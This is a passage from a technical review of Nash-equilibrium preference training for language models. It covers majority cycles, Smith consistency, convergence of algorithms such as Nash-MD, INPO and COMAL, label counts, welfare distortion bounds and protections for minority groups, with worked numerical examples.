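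A cycle from one judge also differs from Condorcet's because the judge must be inconsistent, while a majority can form a cycle even when every voter is consistent. When developers train on the judge's verdicts, the payoff table can still contain a cycle, and the Nash equilibrium is still a sensible response to it. But the Smith set then reflects the judge's preferences, so keeping a policy inside it guarantees nothing about what most people prefer.

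### Noise, mixed criteria and lasting disagreement

Labelling noise can create cycles where the population has none. Suppose the rewards are those in the drinks example and a different person labels each of the three pairs once. The three labels form a cycle 13% of the time, although everyone's choices come from the same Bradley–Terry model. When three people each rank all the drinks and we take majorities, a cycle forms 1.1% of the time. Researchers who count cycles in sparse labels without allowing for this noise will find many that the population does not have.

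Combining several criteria can also produce a cycle, even without noise. Suppose a judge ranks three answers 1-2-3 for accuracy, 2-3-1 for brevity and 3-1-2 for tone and, of any two answers, prefers the one that wins on more criteria. Answer 1 then beats 2, 2 beats 3 and 3 beats 1, which is Condorcet's example with criteria in place of voters.

Zhang and colleagues attribute such cycles to reducing several objectives to a single measure, but not every such reduction allows them. If the judge scores each answer separately on each criterion and adds the scores with fixed weights, every answer has one total and a cycle is impossible. The cycle arises when the judge counts how many criteria each answer wins, or when the weights change from one pair to another. Developers can remove it by fixing the weights, but they then have to decide how much weight to give accuracy relative to brevity.

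Lasting disagreement between people is the remaining source of cycles. It is also the strongest argument for treating alignment as a game, because neither more labels nor better instructions would remove these cycles.

The number of labels needed to establish such a cycle depends on the size of the majorities. The table assumes that a separate group of people judges each of the three pairs. Researchers declare a cycle only if all three majorities are significantly above one half at the 5% level, and they want an 80% chance of detecting a real cycle.

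| True majority on each pair | People needed per pair |
|---|---|
| 67% | about 80 |
| 60% | about 240 |
| 55% | about 960 |
| 51% | about 24,000 |

An ordinary study could detect cycles with majorities of 60% or more, and these are also the cycles that would matter in practice. In a cycle of 51% majorities, the answers are nearly tied.

A useful dataset would include several hundred prompts, on matters of taste and opinion as well as fact, with perhaps eight answers to each. The answers should come from the model being trained, because answers from different models vary more in quality, which makes cycles less likely. A few hundred people would compare every pair of answers to each prompt. Some would judge the same pairs again a week later, to show how often individuals contradict themselves, and others would judge each criterion separately.

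Researchers could then fit a Bradley–Terry model, simulate labels from it with the same number of people per pair, and compare the number of cycles in the simulated and real data. If real cycles were no more common than simulated ones, noise would be enough to explain them. If they were more common, it would be most useful to know how often they left a prompt without a Condorcet winner, and by what margins. Researchers could also use the same data to check how often the fitted reward was highest for the Condorcet winner when there was one.

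## Whether trained models reach the equilibrium

Smith consistency is a property of the exact equilibrium of a game without a KL penalty. In practice, training keeps a penalty, runs for a limited number of steps and uses estimated preferences. Each of these can leave some probability outside the Smith set, even on a prompt with a clear Condorcet winner.

### How much the penalty leaves outside

The penalised equilibrium gives each answer y a probability proportional to μ(y) · exp(s(y)/τ), where s(y) is y's win rate against that equilibrium. With only two answers, s(a) − s(b) equals P(a over b) − 1/2 whatever the policy is, so the odds of a against b are

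(μ(a)/μ(b)) · exp((P(a over b) − 1/2)/τ).

If 60% of people prefer a and the reference model μ gives both answers equal probability, the odds of a are exp(0.1/τ). The table gives the probability of the majority's answer for three preference splits.

| Split | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.01 | τ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51:49 | 52% | 73% | over 99.99% |
| 60:40 | 73% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 90:10 | 98% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

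For any positive τ, the equilibrium puts some probability outside the Smith set. How much matters in practice, and it depends on the reference model μ as well as τ. If μ makes the minority's answer 1,000 times as likely as the majority's, the 60:40 equilibrium gives the minority's answer 99.7% of the time at τ = 0.1, and the majority's answer 96% of the time at τ = 0.01.

The number of rival answers has a similar effect. Suppose one answer beats each of 1,000 others 60:40, the others are evenly matched, and μ gives all of them equal probability. The winner's odds are exp(0.1/τ)/1,000, so it gets 0.3% of the probability at τ = 0.1 and 96% at τ = 0.01. With a million rivals, it gets only 2% at τ = 0.01. To give the winner 95%, τ has to be about 0.01 with a thousand rivals and 0.006 with a million, so a moderate cut in τ makes up for a large increase in the number of answers.

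The penalty also weakens the guarantee that the policy wins at least half the time against any other. The policy that splits 73:27 in the 60:40 case wins only 47% of the time against a model that always gives the majority's answer.

### How the algorithms work

Munos and colleagues call their algorithm Nash-MD. MD stands for mirror descent, a family of methods that improve a policy in steps while charging it for moving far from where it was. Each step has three parts:

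1. Mix the current policy π with the reference model by multiplying π(y)^(1 − ητ) by μ(y)^(ητ) and rescaling. The number η is the step size.
2. Find each answer's win rate against this mixture.
3. Multiply each answer's probability in the mixture by exp(η · win rate) and rescale.

The mixing pulls the policy back towards the reference model at every step, which stops it from circling. With a step size that shrinks over time, the KL divergence between the penalised equilibrium and the policy after T steps is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)). Reducing the divergence to 0.01 therefore takes at most about 80,000 steps at τ = 0.1 and 8 million at τ = 0.01. A smaller penalty puts the equilibrium closer to the Smith set, but training may need more steps to get equally close to it.

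Nobody can list every possible text, so the practical version works from samples. The model writes one answer, y, and an approximation of the mixture writes another. The preference model estimates how likely people are to prefer y. That estimate, minus 1/2 and minus τ · log(π(y)/μ(y)), is the reward for an ordinary reinforcement-learning update.

Wu and colleagues' self-play method leaves out the reference model. Its ideal update multiplies each answer's probability by exp(η · win rate against the current policy). This works on a prompt with a Condorcet winner. If the winner wins at least a share 1/2 + δ of comparisons with each rival, and η is smaller than δ, its probability rises at every step.

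In a cycle, the same update moves the policy away from the equilibrium. Suppose the equilibrium policy π* gives every answer some probability. Every policy then scores exactly 1/2 against π*, and it follows that one update changes the divergence KL(π*, π) by exactly log Z, where

Z = the sum over y of π(y) · exp(η(s(y) − 1/2)),

and s(y) is now the win rate against the current policy π. The average of s(y) under π is 1/2, because a policy scores 1/2 against itself. The average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average, so Z is at least 1. The divergence therefore grows at every step unless the policy is already at equilibrium.

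The average of all the policies visited during training converges to the equilibrium. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* proves that the duality gap of this average falls in proportion to 1/√T, for a variant in which the preference model changes during training. Using the average means storing every version of the model and picking one at random for each prompt, which is impractical for large models.

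Extragradient methods reduce the circling by looking one step ahead. In rock-paper-scissors, an ordinary update would move a policy that leans towards rock towards paper and overshoot. An extragradient method makes that move provisionally, then updates the original policy using win rates against the provisional one. Since the provisional policy leans towards paper, the corrected step gives scissors more weight. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, prove that in the penalised game, with exact payoffs, the distance to equilibrium shrinks by a constant factor at each step. With sampled payoffs, it shrinks only to a level that depends on the number of samples.

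*Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (INPO; Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) avoids estimating win rates. The current model writes pairs of answers, and a preference model picks the winner of each pair. Training then moves the log-ratio of the winner's probability to the loser's towards a target, which is a weighted average of the same log-ratio under the current policy and under the reference model, plus a fixed bonus. Because both answers come from the current policy, the win-or-loss judgements average out to the win rates. The paper proves that the latest policy approaches the penalised equilibrium at a rate of 1/T.

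Their experiments do not meet the conditions of that proof. They generated eight answers per prompt, found the best and worst in a knockout tournament of eleven comparisons, and trained on that pair. Because the best and worst answers are not two random draws from the policy, the verdicts do not average out as the proof requires.

Algorithms with a fixed reference model can at best reach the penalised equilibrium. *COMAL* (Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2026) avoids this limit by solving the penalised game, making the solution the new reference model, and repeating. It can stop only when the solution equals the reference. At that point every answer the policy gives has the same win rate, as at an unpenalised equilibrium. In the 60:40 case with τ = 0.1, each round multiplies the odds by 2.7, so the probability of the majority's answer rises to 73%, then 88%, then 95%, and exceeds 99.99% after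 ten rounds.

In a test on a three-answer cycle with majorities of 90%, 90% and 80%, COMAL converged to the equilibrium, which gives the answers probabilities of 36%, 27% and 36%. Wu and colleagues' method and repeated versions of two other common algorithms circled away from it. INPO settled at a different point, as expected, because it solves the penalised game.

| Method | Game | What provably converges |
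|---|---|---|
| Nash-MD | Penalised | Latest policy |
| Wu and colleagues' self-play | Unpenalised | Average of all policies |
| Extragradient | Penalised | Latest policy |
| INPO | Penalised | Latest policy, and the average |
| COMAL | Unpenalised | Latest policy, if some equilibrium uses every answer |

The condition in the last row limits the theorem to prompts where the Smith set contains every answer, because an equilibrium never uses answers outside that set. Smith consistency excludes nothing on those prompts. The method often works on prompts the theorem doesn't cover. If a Condorcet winner beats every rival with probability at least 1/2 + δ, each exact round raises the winner's log-probability by at least δ(1 − p)/τ, where p is the winner's probability after the round, so p approaches 1.

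Training runs are also far from meeting the conditions of the proofs. INPO ran for three rounds and COMAL for 18. In the setting with the weakest penalty, Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues used a τ of about 0.0007. For that τ, their theorem on solving the penalised game requires a step size of at most about 0.0013, and they used 500. One round of fine-tuning completes only part of such a large step, so training can still be stable, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it.

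### The three-colour test

The most direct test of whether training finds the equilibrium uses a game small enough to solve by hand. Maura-Rivero and colleagues started from Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from 2024 without instruction tuning, and asked for its favourite colour. The prompt ended just before the answer, which was a single word: red, green or blue. For each simulated population, they made 2,048 comparisons by drawing two colours and one person at random, or about 680 comparisons per pair of colours.

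| Population | Reward training | Self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Five people, three colours (blue wins every vote) | Almost always red | Almost always blue |
| The same people, without green | Almost always blue | Almost always blue |
| Three people whose rankings form a cycle | Always green in the run shown | About 33% each |

The results match the theory. Reward training followed the Borda count in the first population and collapsed to one arbitrary colour when preferences formed a cycle, while self-play reached the equilibrium each time.

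The experimental setup made the task easier than training on text. Both methods had a KL coefficient of zero, so neither was penalized for moving away from the reference model. In the self-play runs, 10% of every batch was sampled uniformly from the three colours, so the model kept exploring all of them. Self-play also read the vote shares directly from the dataset instead of learning a preference model, whereas the reward method had to fit a reward. The self-play algorithm as written returns a mixture of all the policies from training, and in a cycle this average can be close to equilibrium even if no single policy is. Self-play trained for 30 epochs and the reward-trained policy for 4, but more training would not have helped the reward method because its target was the wrong colour.

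Experiments with one-word answers can show that a language model's weights can represent a mixed strategy and that gradient training can find it. They leave out the main difficulties of text, such as paraphrases, differences in length and good answers that the model never happens to write. Estimating the preferences was also easy, because with 680 labels a 60% majority is more than five standard errors above one half. If the population had split 51:49 between two colours, a sample of that size would have had the wrong majority about 30% of the time.

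### Comparisons on real text

Munos and colleagues trained models to summarise online posts and had PaLM 2 Large compare the summaries with those of a reward-trained baseline. They varied how much of the reference model they mixed into the opponent each model trained against, from none (pure self-play) to all (training only to beat the reference model).

| Share of reference model in the rival | Win rate against reward training |
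|---|---|
| 0 | 48.9% |
| 0.125 | 59.8% |
| 0.25 | 51.9% |
| 0.375 | 56.1% |
| 0.5 | 50.1% |
| 0.625 | 43.6% |
| 0.75 | 28.4% |
| 1 | 14.8% |

The best setting also beat each of the other twelve models in the comparison. But the win rates fall, rise and fall again as the share increases, which suggests that differences of several points between runs are normal. Munos and colleagues did not tune the methods, and they say the experiment was not meant to show that either approach is better.

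Zhang and colleagues trained a Llama-3-8B model and tested it on two standard benchmarks. On AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4 Turbo compares the tested model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's own, with a correction for length. On Arena-Hard, it compares answers to technical questions with those of an older GPT-4. The table gives win rates for training on preferences from either a Bradley–Terry reward model or a model that takes both answers as input.

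| Method | Source of preferences | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated direct preference optimisation | Reward model | 28.3% | 24.2% |
| Repeated direct preference optimisation | Pairwise model | 28.5% | 29.6% |
| Wu and colleagues' self-play | Pairwise model | 32.8% | 29.2% |
| INPO | Reward model | 37.6% | 34.7% |
| INPO | Pairwise model | 42.6% | 37.8% |

Most of the improvement that Zhang and colleagues present as evidence for dropping the Bradley–Terry assumption comes from a better training objective, which developers could use with a reward model. INPO beats repeated direct preference optimisation by 9.3 points on AlpacaEval when both methods use the same Bradley–Terry reward model, whose preferences cannot form a cycle. Switching INPO to the pairwise model adds another 5 points, but that may be because the pairwise model is more accurate.

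In theory, removing the KL penalty would bring the target to the Smith set. Doing so lowered INPO's scores slightly, from 42.6% to 41.6% on AlpacaEval with the pairwise model. Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues saw a larger problem in longer runs, where INPO's performance on Llama-3-8B-Instruct dropped sharply after six rounds with a weak penalty. A strong penalty kept training stable but limited how good the model became. COMAL began with a weak penalty, then used a stronger one and refreshed the reference model every six rounds. It kept improving to the end.

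COMAL beat every baseline at least 60% of the time with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and at least 56% with Qwen2.5-7B. The judge was the same preference function used to train the models, an equal mixture of two Bradley–Terry reward models chosen to simulate diverse annotators. With GPT-4 as judge, COMAL's lead mostly disappeared. On Arena-Hard, it scored 41.3% with Llama, against 43.8% for the best baseline, and 63.0% with Qwen, against 64.5%.

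This preference function cannot produce a majority cycle. If the two rewards are r1 and r2, the mixture prefers a to b when σ(r1(a) − r1(b)) + σ(r2(a) − r2(b)) is greater than 1. Since 1 − σ(t) = σ(−t), that happens exactly when r1(a) + r2(a) is greater than r1(b) + r2(b). The sum of the two rewards therefore ranks every pair as the majority does, and apart from ties every prompt has a Condorcet winner. COMAL may well be a better optimiser, but the experiment has no prompts where the game's solution differs from the best answer under a single reward.

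*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* compares preference models while keeping Wu and colleagues' self-play method fixed. On Arena-Hard, the win rate was 40.9% with a Bradley–Terry reward and 42.1% with a preference model that can represent cycles. A model with separate ranking and cyclic parts, together with a training schedule that emphasizes the ranking part first, reached 46.8%. By itself, the ability to represent cycles added 1.2 points, which is small compared with the gains from changing the algorithm.

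None of these text experiments measured how often a model's answers fall in the Smith set. A win rate against a few other models is a weak substitute, because an equilibrium policy must win at least half the time against every possible policy. For example, COMAL's Llama model beat all the other trained models, but it beat the original model 90% of the time, compared with 92% for the model trained by direct preference optimisation. A stricter test would freeze the finished model and train a new rival to beat it. If the rival's win rate stayed near 50%, the model would be close to equilibrium.

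Maura-Rivero and colleagues argue that the Smith set is the right idea for text, where a single best answer is unlikely. For a request to summarise the French Revolution, they imagine a group of good summaries, each of which a majority prefers to any summary outside the group. Checking this would require human votes on every pair in a large sample of answers, and the sample's top group is certain to lie inside the true Smith set only if the sample includes at least one member of that set.

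### How many labels a majority takes

The reliability of a majority vote depends on how many people vote. The table gives the number of independent labels needed to identify the majority's choice with 95% probability.

| True split | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| 60:40 | about 65 |
| 55:45 | about 270 |
| 52:48 | about 1,700 |
| 51:49 | about 6,800 |

These figures are for one pair. Confirming that an answer beats 1,000 others, with a 95% chance of getting every comparison right, takes about 360 labels per pair if all the splits are 60:40 and about 38,000 if they are all 51:49. COMAL's training data covered 64,000 prompts in total, and its labels came from reward models. Querying a model repeatedly measures that model's preference more precisely but adds no information about the population, so it can't replace labels from independent people.

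Developers use neural networks to pool labels from similar prompts, which reduces the number of labels needed but introduces errors that more labels for the same pair would not reveal. Zhang and colleagues cite an accuracy of about 70% for Bradley–Terry reward models at predicting human choices. Some of the shortfall comes from real disagreement between people, so we can't tell from that figure alone how many close majorities a model gets wrong.

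Small errors in estimating close preferences can break Smith consistency but only slightly lower the win rate that the equilibrium guarantees. If every estimated preference is within ε of the true one, a policy that solves the estimated game still wins at least 1/2 − ε of the time against any rival. However, if 51% of people prefer response a to response b and the model estimates 49%, the unpenalised equilibrium always gives b, which is outside the Smith set. Users lose little, because only a slight majority prefers a, but the policy fails Smith consistency completely.

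The KL penalty reduces the effect of such mistakes. With an even reference and τ = 0.01, the correct estimate gives response *a* 73% of the probability and the wrong one gives it 27%. At τ = 0.001, the same error moves nearly all the probability. Developers who lower τ to get closer to Smith consistency therefore also make the model depend more on the contests they can measure least accurately.

### Use in practice

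There is little evidence that anyone deploys Nash-trained models. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, October 2026), a survey, presents Nash training alongside reward-based training and direct preference optimisation, but names no deployed model that uses it. The evidence it cites for Nash training is the 59.8% win rate from Munos and colleagues' 2023 experiment. The main drawback it lists is that Nash training must solve a problem with two opposing players, which requires small, careful updates. The 2026 experiments described here trained open models of up to nine billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial systems.

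Nash training does not differ sharply from ordinary practice, however. Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues show that standard reinforcement-learning algorithms and direct preference optimisation can both carry out the basic step of their method. A developer who already samples answers from the current model and compares them would need to change only the payoff and the rule for updating the reference model. The researchers report that this adds only a few percent to the computation required.

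Deployment settings can also move a model away from the equilibrium. Many applications lower the sampling temperature, which makes likely words even likelier. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most probable next word, so a policy that had learned to split evenly among three answers would give the same one every time.

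## What a majority equilibrium gives minorities and overall welfare

Even a model at the exact equilibrium might not serve minorities well. Liu and colleagues claim that Nash training preserves minority preferences by mixing answers, but an answer's probability in the mixture doesn't reflect its support, as a cycle of three answers shows.

### What the mixing weights measure

Suppose answer 1 beats 2 with a share of 1/2 + x, 2 beats 3 with 1/2 + y, and 3 beats 1 with 1/2 + z. The equilibrium uses all three answers, so each must score exactly 1/2 against it. Against a policy with probabilities p1, p2 and p3, answer 1 gains x·p2 from its win over answer 2 and loses z·p3 to answer 3. These must cancel, and the same holds for the other two answers:

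x·p2 = z·p3, y·p3 = x·p1, z·p1 = y·p2.

The solution is p1 : p2 : p3 = y : z : x. Each answer's probability is proportional to the margin of the contest between the other two.

| Contest | Result | Margin over 50% | Answer not in the contest | Probability of that answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 against 2 | 51:49 | 1 point | 3 | 2% |
| 2 against 3 | 80:20 | 30 points | 1 | 73% |
| 3 against 1 | 60:40 | 10 points | 2 | 24% |

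If everyone ranks all three answers, these results are possible only when 31% to 40% of people rank answer 1 first, 40% to 49% rank answer 2 first and 11% to 20% rank answer 3 first. The answer with the most first choices therefore gets 24%, and the answer with the second most gets 73%.

An answer can also lose probability by becoming more popular. If answer 1's share against answer 2 rises from 51% to 55%, answer 1's probability falls from 73% to 67%, and answer 3's rises from 2% to 11%. If that share instead drops to 49%, answer 2 beats both rivals and gets all the probability, so answer 1 falls from 73% to zero. In the example from Munos and colleagues, the equilibrium barely moves when opinion shifts slightly, but this does not hold for cycles in which one answer beats another only narrowly.

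*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) gives a formula for the equilibrium when three groups rank the answers 1-2-3, 2-3-1 and 3-1-2 and no group is a majority. Each answer's probability is 1 minus twice the share of people who rank it second. If the groups are 42%, 33% and 25% of the population, answers 1, 2 and 3 have probabilities of 50%, 16% and 34%. The group of 33% gets its favourite about half as often as the group of 25% does.

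The equilibrium's weights are chosen to make the policy hard to beat, not to represent people. When there is a Condorcet winner, the equilibrium puts all its weight on that response and none on the one a 49% minority prefers. The matching policy and the proportional rules are designed to prevent this.

### The guarantee for average welfare

The best defense of Nash training concerns welfare across the population. A comparison shows which of two answers a person prefers, but not by how much. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure how much average welfare can be lost without this information.

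They give each person a utility u between 0 and 1 for every answer and assume the person prefers a to b with probability σ(β(u(a) − u(b))), where β measures how reliably choices follow utilities. At β = 5, a person chooses the higher-utility answer 73% of the time when the utilities differ by 0.2, and 99% of the time when they differ by 1. Each individual follows a Bradley–Terry model, but different people can have completely different utilities, so majorities can still form cycles.

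The distortion of a training method is the highest average utility any policy could achieve divided by the average utility of the policy the method produces, measured in the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means the method can lose half the achievable utility.

For Nash training, the distortion is at most

D = (β/2) · (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β)),

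which is close to β/2 when β is large. If each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a lower distortion for every number of answers. Halpern and colleagues include the upper bound in their survey as Theorem 7 and credit it to Gölz and colleagues, whose paper also proves the lower bound. Maximal lotteries therefore have the smallest worst-case distortion of any rule that uses anonymous comparisons of this kind.

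The proof of the upper bound is short.

1. Let c = σ(β) − 1/2. For any utilities u and v between 0 and 1, σ(β(u − v)) − 1/2 is at most (β/4)·u − c·v. If u is at least v, this holds because the curve σ is steepest at zero, where the slope is β/4, and c is at most β/4. If u is below v, it holds because the curve bends, so that a gap of v − u costs at least c·(v − u).
2. Let π be the equilibrium policy and π\* the policy with the highest average utility. Average the inequality over all people, with u the utility of π's answer and v that of π\*'s answer. The left side becomes π's share of the vote against π\*, minus 1/2. In equilibrium this is at least 0.
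3. So β/4 times π's average utility is at least c times π\*'s, and the ratio of the two utilities is at most β/(4c), which equals D.

The lower bound comes from a population in which a few people care intensely. At β = 5, suppose 2.5% of people have utility 1 for one special answer and 0 for every other answer. Everyone else has utility 0.01 for each ordinary answer and 0 for the special one. Every comparison then splits 50:50, because the minority almost always choose the special answer and the majority choose against it only slightly more than half the time. The special answer has an average utility of 0.025, and the others have 0.010. No method can identify the special answer from these comparisons, so when there are many answers, any method will almost always miss it and lose a factor of 2.5 in average utility.

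The guarantee still holds with a KL penalty, since the proof requires only that no permitted rival beats the policy. With the penalty, Gölz and colleagues compare the trained policy with the best policy that is at least as close to the reference model, which is an easier test to pass. If the reference model almost never gives a good answer, neither do nearby policies, so the trained model can meet the guarantee while serving people badly.

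The result is a strong comparison between methods but a weaker guarantee for users, since Nash training at β = 5 can still lose 60% of the achievable utility. Low distortion also doesn't protect minorities. If 60% of people have utility 1 for answer a and 0 for b, and 40% have the reverse, always giving a has a distortion of exactly 1, but the 40% get zero utility.

The limit also depends on how few comparisons developers collect from each person. Halpern and colleagues report that developers cannot use a single comparison per annotator to distinguish a population that is indifferent from one that is evenly split between strong opposing views. With two comparisons from each annotator, developers can identify the mix of views under certain structural assumptions, and could then optimise for other goals, such as protecting the people who are worst off. How long people take to choose may also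 indicate how strongly they feel.

### The matching figure for reward-based training

Without a KL penalty, reward-based training gives the answer with the highest Borda score. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion is at most D² and, for large β, at least about β, twice the figure for Nash training.

| β | Nash training, guaranteed distortion | Reward-based training without a penalty, guaranteed distortion |
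|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 25 |

The gap between the two methods is small when choices are noisy and grows as choices become more reliable. The right-hand column is only an upper bound, so the true gap may be smaller.

With a KL constraint, the worst case for reward-based training grows exponentially with β. The construction has three answers, a, b and c, and annotators nearly always compare a or b with c. At β = 5, suppose 97% of people have utilities of 0.2 for a, 0 for b and 1 for c, while 3% have utility 1 for b and 0 for the rest. Answer b wins 3.6% of its comparisons with c, and a wins 3.2%, so b gets a slightly higher reward. Answer a would win 71% of direct comparisons with b, but annotators compare the two so rarely that this barely affects the fit.

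If the reference model almost never gives c, the constraint rules out c, and training leads to b, whose average utility is 0.03, rather than a, whose average utility is 0.19. At β = 10, with a suitably smaller minority, a's average utility can be more than 600 times b's. Nash training would lead to a, because it uses the preference between a and b no matter how rarely annotators were asked to compare them.

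This figure overstates how badly reward-based training usually does. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues trace the exponential loss to a mismatch between the distribution of answers that annotators compare and the distribution that the reference model produces. They study reward-based training with clipping, which limits how large a reward can be. In a representative regime, its distortion is of order β·B, up to logarithmic factors, where B bounds the logarithm of the ratio between the two distributions. When the distributions are the same, the distortion is of order β, the best possible up to a constant.

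Developers are close to that favourable case if they collect comparisons between the reference model's own answers, but may not be if they reuse comparisons of other models' answers. If one model gives each token of a 100-token answer 10% less probability than another model does, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities for the whole answer is already 10.5.

The main welfare argument for Nash training is therefore its robustness. Its welfare guarantee holds whichever pairs annotators compare, provided the estimated preferences are accurate, whereas reward-based training needs well-matched data to come within a constant factor of that guarantee.

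### Guarantees for particular groups

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, point out that the welfare guarantee for Nash training covers the population as a whole but not subgroups, so a group can do badly even when the average is good. They propose giving different users different policies, based on information the model already has about them, such as their settings or custom instructions.

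Developers first list the groups, which may overlap. For each sampled user, the algorithm combines the policies it keeps for that user's groups, observes one comparison and updates those policies. The resulting policy approaches the bound D for every listed group at once, measured against the best single policy for each group. When nearly all members of a group share a favourite answer that the KL constraint allows, the group's distortion approaches 1.

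The amount of data needed depends mostly on the size of the smallest group. A group that makes up 5% of the population needs about 20 times as many sampled users as a group that includes everyone, but adding more groups increases the requirement only slightly. Choosing which pairs to compare also reduces the data needed. With 100 answers, the requirement scales with 99 if the algorithm picks one answer from its current policy, and with 4,950 if it picks pairs at random.

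Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training and other ratings to measure welfare. The average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.28 with Nash training and 1.08 with their group-based method, which means the group got about 78% and 93%, respectively, of the utility of its own best policy. The test had only four options, so it provides little evidence about open-ended text. The method guarantees nothing to a minority that developers leave off the list of groups or whose membership the model cannot observe.

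Developers could also limit the harm directly. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows how to maximise average utility while capping how much any individual or group loses. The method assumes that utilities are weighted sums of known features. It also requires an estimate of each person's or group's utilities, which pooled, anonymous comparisons do not provide.

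### Near-duplicate answers

Adding an equally liked second wording of an answer can change which answer reward-based training favors, while the equilibrium only splits that answer's probability between the two wordings. In the population split 42%, 33% and 25%, with answer 4 included, an ordinary fitted reward ranks answer 1 just above answer 2. Suppose we add a second wording of answer 3 that people like exactly as much as the first. Answer 1 loses to both wordings and answer 2 beats both, so answer 1's average share of the vote falls from 56% to 52% and answer 2's rises from 55% to 60%. Reward-based training then switches from answer 1 to answer 2. The equilibrium still gives answers 1 and 2 probabilities of 50% and 16%, and the two wordings of answer 3 share the remaining 34%.

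That protection covers only copies that people treat identically. In the earlier cycle, with contests of 51:49, 80:20 and 60:40, the equilibrium gives answer 1 a probability of 73%. A new wording of answer 2 might raise its support against answer 1 from 49% to 51%, and people might also slightly prefer it to the original wording. If it still beats answer 3 with 80%, it is a Condorcet winner, and answer 1's probability drops to zero.

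For a fixed population with a unique equilibrium, a close enough copy of its preferences changes the welfare totals only slightly. But no single degree of closeness guarantees this for every population, because some population may have a contest whose margin is smaller than the copy's error.

Invariance to exact duplicates is therefore of little practical use, because developers can merge identical texts before training. Paraphrases, reordered explanations and longer or shorter versions of the same answer are harder to handle, and language models produce many of them. The weighting scheme that makes fitted rewards stable does not help with these near-duplicates, because it changes how much each comparison counts, and the equilibrium depends only on the preference for each pair.

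Estimation error makes the problem worse. Suppose one opinion has 20 wordings, each with a true share of 48% against the rival opinion, and the preference model's estimates have independent errors of about two points. On average, the highest of the 20 estimates will be about 3.7 points too high, so that wording appears to win with nearly 52%. An opinion with only one wording doesn't get this advantage. But when wordings differ in quality, choosing the best one is an improvement, so developers should not want a method that ignores every small difference.

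### Letting users choose among several answers

Letting users choose among several answers might satisfy people who want different things, which a single answer cannot do. In *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, Cai and Zheng (2026) have the model give k answers and let the user pick a favourite. They measure how often people like at least one of the k answers at least as much as a single answer from any rival policy.

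Sampling several answers from a Nash-trained model may not satisfy more users. If 51% of users prefer coffee and 49% prefer tea, the equilibrium always gives coffee, so ten samples satisfy no more users than one. Cai and Zheng instead train the model in a game with k + 1 players. Each player gives one answer and wins if the user prefers it to all the others.

- When all the players use the same policy, none of them can win more than 1/(k + 1) of the time on average.
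- At a symmetric equilibrium, a player who switches to another policy does no better than that.
- So k answers drawn from the equilibrium policy match or beat any rival's single answer at least k/(k + 1) of the time.

The guarantee is 67% for two answers, 75% for three and 90% for nine. No method can do better in general, because if people rank a very large number of answers completely at random, each of any k + 1 answers is equally likely to be the favourite. A rival answer therefore beats all k others 1/(k + 1) of the time.

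How much a minority gets depends on how the game scores two equivalent answers. For people with complete rankings, Cai and Zheng count an identical answer as a loss for the single player. With two possible answers, the symmetric equilibrium of the one-answer game (k = 1) gives coffee 51% and tea 49%, which is preference matching, not the Nash-training solution. But long texts are almost never identical. Two wordings of the coffee answer will more often split the vote evenly, and then the one-answer game always gives coffee.

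With evenly split votes and k = 2 answers, if 51% of people prefer coffee and 49% prefer tea, the equilibrium gives coffee 53% of the time and tea 47%. A tea drinker who sees two answers then sees tea at least once 72% of the time, instead of never. The answer preferred by a 20% minority still never appears until the model gives at least five answers, because an answer needs the support of more than 1/(k + 1) of people to enter the mixture.

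The main drawbacks are that users have to read several answers and that training becomes harder. With more than two players, self-play is not guaranteed in general to converge to the equilibrium. However, Cai and Zheng prove that gradient-based self-play stops changing once it reaches a symmetric equilibrium, and that if it converges, it converges to such an equilibrium.

### A second answer that responds to the first

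Pásztor and colleagues instead have two policies answer in turn, as a Stackelberg game. The leader answers first. The follower sees that answer and tries to give one that people prefer, so the leader learns to give answers that are hard to improve on. Without penalties, the game always has a solution in which neither policy needs to randomise.

In a three-answer cycle, the follower gives whichever answer beats the previous one, so it gives all three answers in three turns. If three equal groups each favour a different answer, a user sees their favourite within two turns 67% of the time, compared with 56% for two draws from the Nash equilibrium. Within three turns, the figures are 100% and 70%.

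The follower still serves the majority, though. In the cycle with groups of 42%, 33% and 25%, the leader gives answer 1 and the follower replies with 3, which 58% prefer to 1. These two answers include the favourites of 67% of people, while answers 1 and 2 would include those of 75%. When there is a Condorcet winner, the leader gives it and the follower's best reply is the same answer, because nothing beats it. A user in the 49% minority therefore gets the majority's answer however many times they ask.

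The leader also breaks Smith consistency, because it chooses the answer whose worst defeat is the narrowest. In the same population with answer 4 included, answers 1 and 4 each get 42% of the vote in their worst defeat, so the leader is indifferent between them, even though answer 4 loses to every other answer. If a few people in the largest group moved answer 3 above answer 1, the leader would always give answer 4.

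Pásztor and colleagues ran experiments with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small open model, and scored answers with a preference model built from human ratings of five qualities. The table shows how often the preference model preferred the leader's and the follower's answers.

| Compared with | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 73% | 80% |
| Reward-based training | 61% | 66% |
| Nash training | 50% | 59% |
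| The leader's own answer | – | 61% |

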